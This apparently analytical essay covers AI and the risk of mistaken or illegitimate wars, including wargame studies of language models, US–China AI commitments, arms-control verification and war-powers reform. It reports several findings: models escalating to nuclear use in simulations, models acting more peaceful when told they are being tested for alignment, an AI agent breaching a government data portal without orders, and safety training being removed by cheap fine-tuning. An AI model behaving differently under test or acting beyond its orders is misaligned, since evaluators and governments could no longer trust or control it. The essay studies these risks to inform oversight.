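Automatic weapons could take away the time diplomats need to stop the fighting. Suppose each side answers an attack with one that is 20% stronger. The twentieth reply is then about 38 times as strong as the first attack. Diplomats have five days before the fighting reaches that point if officials take six hours to approve each reply, but at most twenty minutes if machines reply within a minute.

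Warships already carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, which rarely makes a crisis worse. But even defensive systems make mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one. The risk is greater when a system strikes back at the ship or network that an attack seemed to come from, because it may choose the wrong one.

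### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested what language models might advise by having them play national leaders. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Schneider and colleagues ran wargames with five models that are now obsolete. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

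Later studies used newer models or many more runs. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, asked models how willing they were to order various invasions. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play rival leaders in nuclear crises. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, examined whether models become more peaceful when they know they are being tested.

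| Study | Models | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin, 2025 | GPT-4o mini, with checks on four others | 640 scenarios, 100 runs each | Average support for invading was 35 out of 100, and 21% of answers were above 50 |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games, 329 turns | At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight American and Chinese models | About 380,000 answers | In escalation scenarios, models chose nuclear threats or use in 8% to 23% of answers, and use alone in under 2% |
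| Chupilkin, 2026 | 20 models from 13 developers | 12,800 answers | Average willingness to start a war was 21 out of 100, or 7 when told of a test |

None of these four studies gave humans the same task as the models. In 2024, however, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis without nuclear options. Payne writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that they could be more aggressive.

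*The Prompt War* bears most directly on legitimacy because it covers several kinds of war. GPT-4o mini's average support was 43 for defending a partner against invasion and 36 for air strikes to protect civilians. It was 33 both for toppling a government suspected of rebuilding weapons of mass destruction and for invading a neighbour that was leaving the country's sphere of influence, and 30 for seizing a self-governing island. This order is reasonable, but the gaps are small compared with the 26 points that strong domestic support added to the average. A popular invasion of the neighbour would therefore score about 46, and unpopular air strikes to protect civilians about 23.

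In Payne's games, both sides moved at the same time and could announce one move while making another. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and no model ever chose any of the eight that involved conceding something. When one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and in every game with one. This is worrying in a model that advises a government, because governments in a crisis often issue ultimatums with deadlines.

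Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the questions about escalation. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and something milder in others. An official who wanted a particular answer could exploit this by repeating the question. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, asking it ten times gives an 89% chance of getting that recommendation at least once. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) lists "decision laundering" among the dangers of wargames that use language models, and repeating the question would be an easy way to do it.

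### What the games measure

Payne's models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, while those tested by Jensen and colleagues hardly ever recommended using them. Part of the difference comes from the number of decisions in each of Payne's games. The games had two players and lasted almost 16 turns on average, so if each decision carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, just under half of the games would include it. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so much of the remaining difference probably comes from how the researchers designed the tests.

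League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation depends most on the goals given to the models. In their wargame, two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a border dispute. The models avoided war even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, but they began using nuclear weapons once Red had an explicit goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms. However, League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so either difference might explain why their first games were calmer than Payne's. Escalation also often stayed limited in the model runs behind RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, and decisive victories were rare.

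*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes models' failure to de-escalate to the texts they learn from. Nuclear strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve but much less about accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

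Panda and Reddie also argue that these games show how models behave, not how people would. But models can sometimes imitate people. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), simulated groups responded in the same direction as human groups in five of six comparisons, all from experiments on hawkish bias. Guessing would get at least five right about one time in nine, so this is weak evidence that a model could predict what a real cabinet would do.

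Small changes in wording can alter a model's advice. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the prompt primed them with coercion, while an appeal to norms strongly reduced escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nuclear decision in different languages. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

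In Chupilkin's 2026 study, all 20 models became less willing to start a war when he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" to the prompt. A military could therefore approve a model that passes a safety test but gives more warlike advice in a crisis. Without the added sentence, the chance of success influenced 17 of the 20 models more than any other factor, including civilian deaths. Because so many models shared this priority, asking models from several developers may be a weaker check than it seems.

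These games cannot show what a government's own system would advise, because that system would have secret data and its own instructions, and officers could question its answers. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) opposes letting AI make nuclear decisions, and most nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of them, but a model can still influence those humans. The games suggest that whoever writes the model's instructions can shift its advice a great deal, perhaps without meaning to, since an order to resolve a dispute "on our terms" would sound normal in a military headquarters.

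### Attacks that no government ordered

AI agents can also act without orders. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia is an American ally, so it had little reason to suspect an attack by the United States.

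Suppose US Cyber Command tells an AI agent to map the Chinese military's supply systems, and the agent goes on to enter a network that controls missiles. Chinese technicians can see the intrusion but not the agent's instructions. Some of China's missiles, such as the DF-26, can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so Chinese leaders might suspect that the United States is preparing to disable their nuclear forces.

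An American denial would not help much. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 20% chance that the breach was an accident. They are sure Washington would deny ordering an accidental breach, and think there is a 90% chance it would deny ordering a deliberate one. A denial should then raise their estimate that it was an accident only to about 22%. Washington could offer stronger evidence by handing over the agent's logs, but these might reveal how American cyber operations work. A three-month delay, as in Australia, would look like a cover-up.

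Payne built this problem into his games. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's move with a harsher one, and the opponent could not tell it was an accident. Three moves in the tournament amounted to all-out nuclear war. A model deliberately chose one, and the simulation produced the other two by escalating moves that were already extreme.

People have also acted without orders in crises. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed to bomb the site responsible if this happened, but Kennedy decided to wait. An AI agent that misunderstood its task could repeat the mistake hundreds of times in an hour, which would make waiting harder.

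Under the standard rules on state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. The United States would therefore probably be responsible for Cyber Command's agent. It would not normally be responsible for a private company's agent unless the government had directed or controlled the operation. In either case, a breach that only copied data would almost certainly not be an armed attack, so China could not lawfully respond with missiles. If China did fire missiles, it would have made the first armed attack, even though an American mistake had provoked the strike.

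### Could AI prevent a war by mistake?

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. Stress does not affect software, and in that case accepting its output would have saved everyone on the plane.

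AI could also give leaders more time. If it analyses satellite images in ten minutes instead of two hours, they have almost two more hours to think or call the other side. This helps only if they use the time that way, and a government that expects its rival to act within minutes may strike sooner instead.

Better information could also correct dangerous beliefs. In 1962 American planners badly underestimated how many Soviet troops were in Cuba and did not know that those troops had tactical nuclear weapons. An invasion could therefore have started a nuclear war that its advocates did not expect. Better intelligence would have strengthened the case against invading.

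However, the sensors that reveal an enemy's intentions can also reveal where its missiles are. If China feared that American AI could find its mobile launchers, it might disperse them early in a crisis or feel pressure to fire them before losing them. Early warning also cannot prevent a war that one side wants. For example, Rhombus Power, an American AI company, claims to have anticipated Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine four months ahead.

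AI seems most likely to prevent a mistaken war in the weeks before a confrontation, while analysts can still check its output, and less likely to help in the last few minutes.

### Is a mistaken war illegitimate?

On 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese boats were attacking them, but no attack took place. Sonar operators had probably mistaken the noise of their own ship for torpedoes, and intelligence analysts misread intercepted messages. Three days later Congress authorised President Johnson to use force, with only two senators voting against.

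A war that began because an AI system wrongly reported an attack would probably break international law, even if leaders honestly believed the report. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence when an armed attack occurs, and a report from software does not prove that one has. When the United States claimed self-defence for its attacks on Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, the International Court of Justice required it to prove that Iran had attacked it first, and ruled in 2003 that it had failed to do so. Some lawyers would excuse a reasonable mistake, but the country attacked by mistake could still defend itself. Leaders who made an honest mistake would probably not be guilty of the crime of aggression.

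A forecast that an enemy is about to attack would be even weaker evidence. Webster's standard for striking first requires a threat that leaves "no moment for deliberation". A government that connected its weapons to a fast warning system might claim to meet that condition, but it would have removed much of the time to deliberate by connecting them.

The domestic test raises a different problem, because an American president may repel a sudden attack without waiting for Congress. A false alarm could therefore lead the country into war without a vote. If an autonomous drone fired first, fighting would begin before the president or Congress had decided anything. Officials might have approved its rules for firing months earlier, with a different enemy in mind. Congress could authorise the war afterwards, as it did in 1964, but its members could hardly check evidence from a secret model.

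A country has no just cause for a war of self-defence against another that has not attacked and is not about to, even if everyone on the attacking side believes otherwise. McMahan distinguishes between permission and excuse in the case of soldiers. Applied to leaders, the distinction implies that an honest mistake may excuse the war but does not make it just. The excuse is stronger if the leader checked carefully. A president who acted after several independent sources agreed would have a better excuse than one who asked an AI model once, or kept asking until its answer matched his view.

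## Agreements and promises that could restrain the two powers

The United States and China have made a few short promises to each other about military AI since 2024, none of which is a treaty. They mostly concern keeping humans in charge of weapons, which could prevent some mistakes but does not stop humans from choosing to start a war.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the clearest promise in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting instead of a joint text, but both included this point. The leaders also said their countries should develop military AI prudently, but did not explain what that would require.

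The promise covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. A president who ordered a launch because software had wrongly detected incoming missiles would not have broken the promise. The Pentagon went further in its 2022 nuclear policy, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. Neither country can inspect the other's launch systems, so each has to trust the other to keep the promise. It is still fairly believable, because few leaders would want to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

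Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a much wider understanding on 20 November 2026, the day after Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. He said in a television interview that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". A week later, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained how this would work.

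China's account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article does not mention military decisions, and it presents human control as something Xi called for rather than a joint agreement. It does report that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", which might eventually contain a firmer commitment. Trump warned during the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

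Even if Xi agreed to exactly what Bessent described, the wording would leave much unclear. "Any military decisions" would cover a ship's gun that shoots down missiles automatically, which neither navy is likely to give up. The limit on autonomy covers only "major" actions, and nobody has said what counts as major. American lawyers thought the raid on Caracas was too limited to be a war. Either government could similarly classify a drone skirmish or a cyberattack on a port as minor if it wanted machines to handle it.

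"Involved" is an even weaker word, because it covers an officer who approves 1,000 targets in a minute or one who switches on a swarm of drones and stops monitoring it. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is also vague but at least requires someone to use judgment. Bessent also said that no major operation should be "launched" without a human, which would let machines run the operation afterwards. As far as anyone knows, the bombing of Iran, including the strike on the school in Minab, met his standard.

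An outsider could sometimes prove that no human approved an attack. If a drone returns fire within a tenth of a second, nobody had time to decide. If 50 officers approve 1,000 strikes in ten minutes, each officer has an average of 30 seconds per strike. But a slower response doesn't prove that a human approved it, because engineers can program a machine to wait. Records of who approved each strike would be better evidence, but neither military is likely to show them to the other, and either could forge them.

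A less ambitious agreement from September 2026 may be more useful. During Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical texts from the White House and China's State Council, except that the American text uses "SI" where the Chinese text uses "AI". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

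The incident channel would be useful if one country's AI agent broke into the other's networks without orders. A prompt warning from that country would be more convincing than a denial after the other had discovered the breach. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The first AI talks took place within trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). If trade officials also run the channel, they will need a fast way to reach military commanders.

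A hotline also works only if somebody answers it. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore proposes that the two governments talk regularly before a crisis. This seems sensible, because an official is more likely to take a call from someone he already knows. A promise to report incidents is also easier to check than a promise about human involvement. If American technicians find a Chinese agent in their network and Beijing has sent no warning, China either broke its promise or lost track of its own software.

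### The decision in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary bombs. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presented the decision as a step towards an agreement, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) emphasised that American and Russian opposition had prevented a stronger decision.

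A push for negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons failed because Russia objected, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. The conference instead asked countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not create any legal obligations. Experts have two years to draw up the text, according to The Science Diplomat.

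Most governments wanted more. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count as it stood halfway through the conference, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a treaty within a year. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. They did ban blinding lasers in 1995, before armies used them, and both the United States and China later accepted that ban. But the two countries lost little by giving up blinding lasers, and both are counting on drones for a war over Taiwan.

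China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. It defines these weapons narrowly, as lethal and indiscriminate systems that act without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, and learn in ways that go beyond what humans expect. If a ban covered only weapons with all of these features, the PLA could keep any drone that its operators can shut off, and China could support the ban without giving up much that it plans to buy.

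Any text the experts write would probably not cover decision-support systems such as Maven, because humans choose the targets. Compliance would also be difficult to check, because a drone that needs an operator's approval to fire can look exactly like one that does not, and a software update can remove that requirement after the inspectors have left.

### Why AI is hard to limit by treaty

Arms control works best when inspectors have something to count. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each country 18 inspections of the other's sites a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile. AI has no similar unit, because two models of the same size can have very different abilities. A government that promised to destroy a model could also keep a copy on a few hard drives.

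Civilian and military AI often use the same models and chips. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, note that one model can write a legal brief in the morning and draft a phishing campaign at noon, with nothing for an inspector to see in between. They conclude that a treaty with an adversary would be almost impossible to verify. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section of their paper that makes this argument.)

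A paper published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia research institute, also makes a political case against a treaty. It argues that China wants AI arms control because it is behind, and that China would cheat. In its view, American courts would make American companies obey, while the Communist Party would let Chinese ones ignore the rules. The paper favors using export controls to keep chips, chipmaking tools and expertise from China, and developing American AI as fast as possible.

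Dodge and Hochberg seem right that China would have more opportunities to cheat than the United States, since it has no free press and its courts answer to the Party. But they also write that American institutions ruled out any cheating on past arms control agreements. It is doubtful that this holds for treaties in general, since the US attacks on Venezuela and Iran probably violated the UN Charter, which is also a treaty.

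Their main historical examples are German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations during the Cold War. The Soviet record was more mixed than they suggest. After signing the 1972 biological weapons ban, which had no inspections, the Soviet Union built an enormous secret programme. But it mostly kept to numerical limits on long-range missiles, which American satellites could count. AI software is more like biological weapons than missiles, because a small team can hide it and most of the equipment has peaceful uses.

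Inspectors can count chips, as they can missiles. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips might draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and its buildings and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to enforce limits on training large models by monitoring chips. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on, and owners would keep records of each training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check the snapshots against the records, repeating small parts of the training to confirm that the records were genuine. They would also track new chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly collect enough for a large run.

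Inspectors would not need to check many chips. Suppose a company uses 1% of its chips for a forbidden project and inspectors examine 300 chosen at random. The chance that they pick at least one chip used for the project is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This works only for chips the inspectors know about, so they would miss a secret data centre. China also makes some of its own chips, so it would have to let foreigners monitor its factories. Both governments would worry that inspectors were stealing their models.

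Limits on computing also need regular revision. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, a ceiling set today would effectively allow eight times as much training after three years. And monitoring large data centres would not restrict the small models that guide drones. The sceptics therefore seem right about limits on most military uses of AI, but too pessimistic about limits on the largest training runs, which matter most for the race to AGI.

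Dodge and Hochberg's alternative needs much of the same monitoring as a treaty. They describe alleged chip smuggling through Singapore and Chinese attempts to rent restricted chips through the cloud, and say current enforcement is too weak. Any system that could stop these practices would also give inspectors some of the information they would need to verify a treaty. But a treaty would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would also have to find the chips China makes for itself, while export controls only require the United States and its allies to control what they sell.

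### Promises without a treaty

The United States could also promise, without a formal agreement, never to use its AI to threaten China's survival. Patell and Guest call this "restraint" and stress that it would serve American interests, since a preventive war would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. They note that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces during the Cold War for stability rather than for the best chance of victory.

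Anyone can make a promise, so it helps if making or breaking it costs something. Patell and Guest borrow four kinds of costly signal from the political scientist Kai Quek:

| Signal | When the government pays | Possible example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public vow that would embarrass a president who broke it |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Scrapping an expensive weapons programme |
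| Instalment costs | Repeatedly over time | Hosting foreign inspectors at data centres every year |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the cost by acting as promised | Building costly defences that pay off only if it stays on the defensive |

AI weakens such signals in two ways. One is what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Suppose a president would lose 50 points through damage to his reputation if he broke a promise, but gain 1,000 by using superintelligence to dominate China. An aggressive president would make the promise, wait until the technology was ready and then break it. American voters might not punish him, especially if they benefited. Other countries normally punish a cheat in later dealings, but they might no longer be strong enough to do so.

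The other problem, called type shift, is that a government's intentions can change. If each president has an 80% chance of honouring the promise, the chance that three in a row will do so is only about 51%. Even a single president's aims may change once he has power that no leader has held before. A government can show what it wants now by making a large sacrifice, but that sacrifice is much weaker evidence of what its successor will want.

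These problems are less serious if China is unsure that it is in danger. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 30% chance that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 40% chance that it would then use it against China. The chance of disaster is then 6%. If an American promise halves the chance of an attack to 20%, the chance of disaster falls to 3%. If Chinese leaders were certain that AI would be decisive and that the United States would get it first, the same promise would reduce the danger from 40% to 20%, which might still be high enough to make them fight. An American promise is therefore most useful early, before anyone knows how decisive AI will be. It also needs to last only until China expects to catch up.

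A government could instead make its own promise difficult or impossible to break, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, the United States might help China protect the communications that control its nuclear missiles so well that American AI could not disrupt them. This would help with both problems, because a later and more aggressive president could not undo it. But nobody today can be sure what a superintelligence could not break, and Chinese generals would hardly let American engineers near those systems. Patell and Guest admit that their more ambitious ideas, including "active shields" and automatic degradation, are speculative and depend partly on future technology.

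### Could Beijing check a model's rules?

One measure Patell and Guest consider is writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model's specification, the document that sets out how the model should behave. The developer then trains the model to follow it. A rule might forbid the model from helping any government conquer another country or destroy its ability to govern itself.

Chinese officials could easily read a published specification and ask the public version of the model thousands of questions to see whether it refused to plan an invasion. But the American military uses versions tuned for its own purposes on classified networks, so the officials would learn little from these tests about how those versions behave. Even Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude.

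The Pentagon could also remove the rule later. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for less than 20 cents by training it further on ten harmful examples. Newer models may be harder to alter through a company's public tools, but a military that held a model's weights could retrain it as much as it liked. Models may also behave more peacefully when they detect signs of a test, as Chupilkin found.

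A better check would use a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Altering the file almost certainly changes the code. American officials could give their Chinese counterparts the code for an approved model without revealing the model itself, and special chips could report the code of whatever model they were running. But Chinese inspectors would have to trust the chips and know that the American military had no others, which brings back the problem of hidden data centres. They would also need evidence that the approved model followed the rule.

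The rule itself has a deeper problem, because the two governments disagree about what sovereignty covers. If the rule treated Taiwan as part of China, as Beijing claims, the model would have to refuse to help defend the island. If it did not, Chinese leaders would see the rule as partly directed against them. The rule would also need an exception for self-defence, or the model could not help a country like Ukraine strike back at an invader. But a president who wanted to start a war could then call it self-defence, as Trump did with Iran. Models that refuse unlawful orders have the same problem.

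Beijing could therefore verify that the rule exists and that the public model follows it, but not that the American military does. The measure might still be worth taking because it would take little effort. It would also give American engineers a clear standard, and some might resign or talk to journalists if the Pentagon ordered them to remove the rule. That possibility would make the American promise slightly more believable. A similar promise from China would be less believable, because a Chinese engineer who leaked such an order would probably go to prison.

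### Which measures would prevent an illegitimate war?

Most of these measures restrain machines or limit what one great power can do to the other. A leader could comply with nearly all of them while ordering an unprovoked invasion of a weaker country.

| Measure | What it restrains | Could an American president still order the invasion? |
|---|---|---|
| Lima promise, 2024 | Machines deciding to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
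| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Major operations with no human involved | Yes, by approving it himself |
| Future rules from Geneva | Some autonomous weapons | Yes, with other weapons |
| Limits on large training runs | The race to AGI | Yes, with existing AI |
| A promise of restraint | Threats to an adversary's survival | Yes, if the promise did not cover the victim |
| A vote in Congress before any attack | Wars without domestic authority | Only if Congress agreed or he broke the law |

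The first five measures could still prevent some illegitimate wars indirectly. Human approval might stop a drone from firing the first shot in a war that neither side wanted, and a believable promise of restraint would weaken the case for preventive war. But the measures would do little for countries like Venezuela, which the United States attacked because its president chose to.

A new promise not to start wars of aggression would probably add little, because both countries already made one when they accepted the UN Charter. Germany and Japan renounced war in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 and later started wars anyway. Requiring more people to agree before a war begins would be more useful. Patell and Guest include war powers among the institutions that could make American restraint more believable, and stronger legislative control would also protect countries that have no bargaining power.

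### Giving Congress more control

Under current law, Congress can require a president to end a war he has started only by passing a measure that he can veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot bind the executive without sending the president a bill. He can then continue the war with the support of just 34 senators, enough to sustain a veto. Trump vetoed a resolution to end American involvement in Yemen's war in 2019 and another to restrain him from fighting Iran in 2020, and Congress failed to override either veto.

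In 2021 Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders proposed the National Security Powers Act, which Congress never passed. It would have shortened the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit to 20 days and automatically cut off money for any operation that Congress had not approved by then. The president would have had to win a vote to continue an operation, a burden that had fallen on members of Congress who wanted to stop one. The bill would also have defined hostilities to include lethal force used remotely, which would have undermined the argument that drone strikes don't count as hostilities because they don't endanger Americans.

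That definition is the most important part of the bill for AI, because it would make the law depend on the force Americans use as well as the danger they face. Congress could act on this soon, because the Pentagon wants a law to establish its Autonomous Warfare Command. Lawmakers could approve the command on the condition that Congress votes before its weapons attack another country, except to repel an attack. However, the Pentagon has said it could delegate existing authorities if Congress did not act, and a president could veto a bill containing that condition.

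A 20-day limit would not have stopped the raid on Caracas, which was over in a few hours. Only requiring Congress to vote beforehand could stop such a raid. Presidents object that Congress is slow and leaks secrets. That objection is serious when hostages are about to die, but weak when the government has spent months rehearsing an attack. Cutting off funds may restrain a president less once he has warehouses full of drones. Paying for their fuel and operators would still be illegal, but the ban would work only if officials obeyed it, and courts have rarely forced presidents to end wars.

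Congress can also approve bad wars, as it did in 1964 based on a reported attack that had not happened. Its vote satisfies only the test of domestic authority. Still, a public debate forces a president to explain his reasons and lets opponents question the evidence before the bombing starts. A vote might have been particularly useful before the Iran war, because the administration would have had to defend Marco Rubio's account of why the threat was imminent.

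Similar reform in China would achieve little while the Party controls the legislature. The Anti-Secession Law lets the leadership attack Taiwan first and report to the legislature afterwards. Sceptics could therefore object, as Dodge and Hochberg do to treaties, that new rules would restrain only the United States. The objection is weaker against a requirement to vote, which would still let the United States defend itself and would mainly restrict wars of choice.

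The defence of Taiwan is the hardest case. If China invaded without attacking American forces, a president who had to wait for Congress might act too late for intervention to work. Congress could avoid this delay by authorising the president in advance to defend the island if China attacked first. That would make an American response more certain, which might deter an invasion. But Beijing could see the vote as a step towards supporting Taiwan's independence, so Congress would need to choose the timing and wording carefully.
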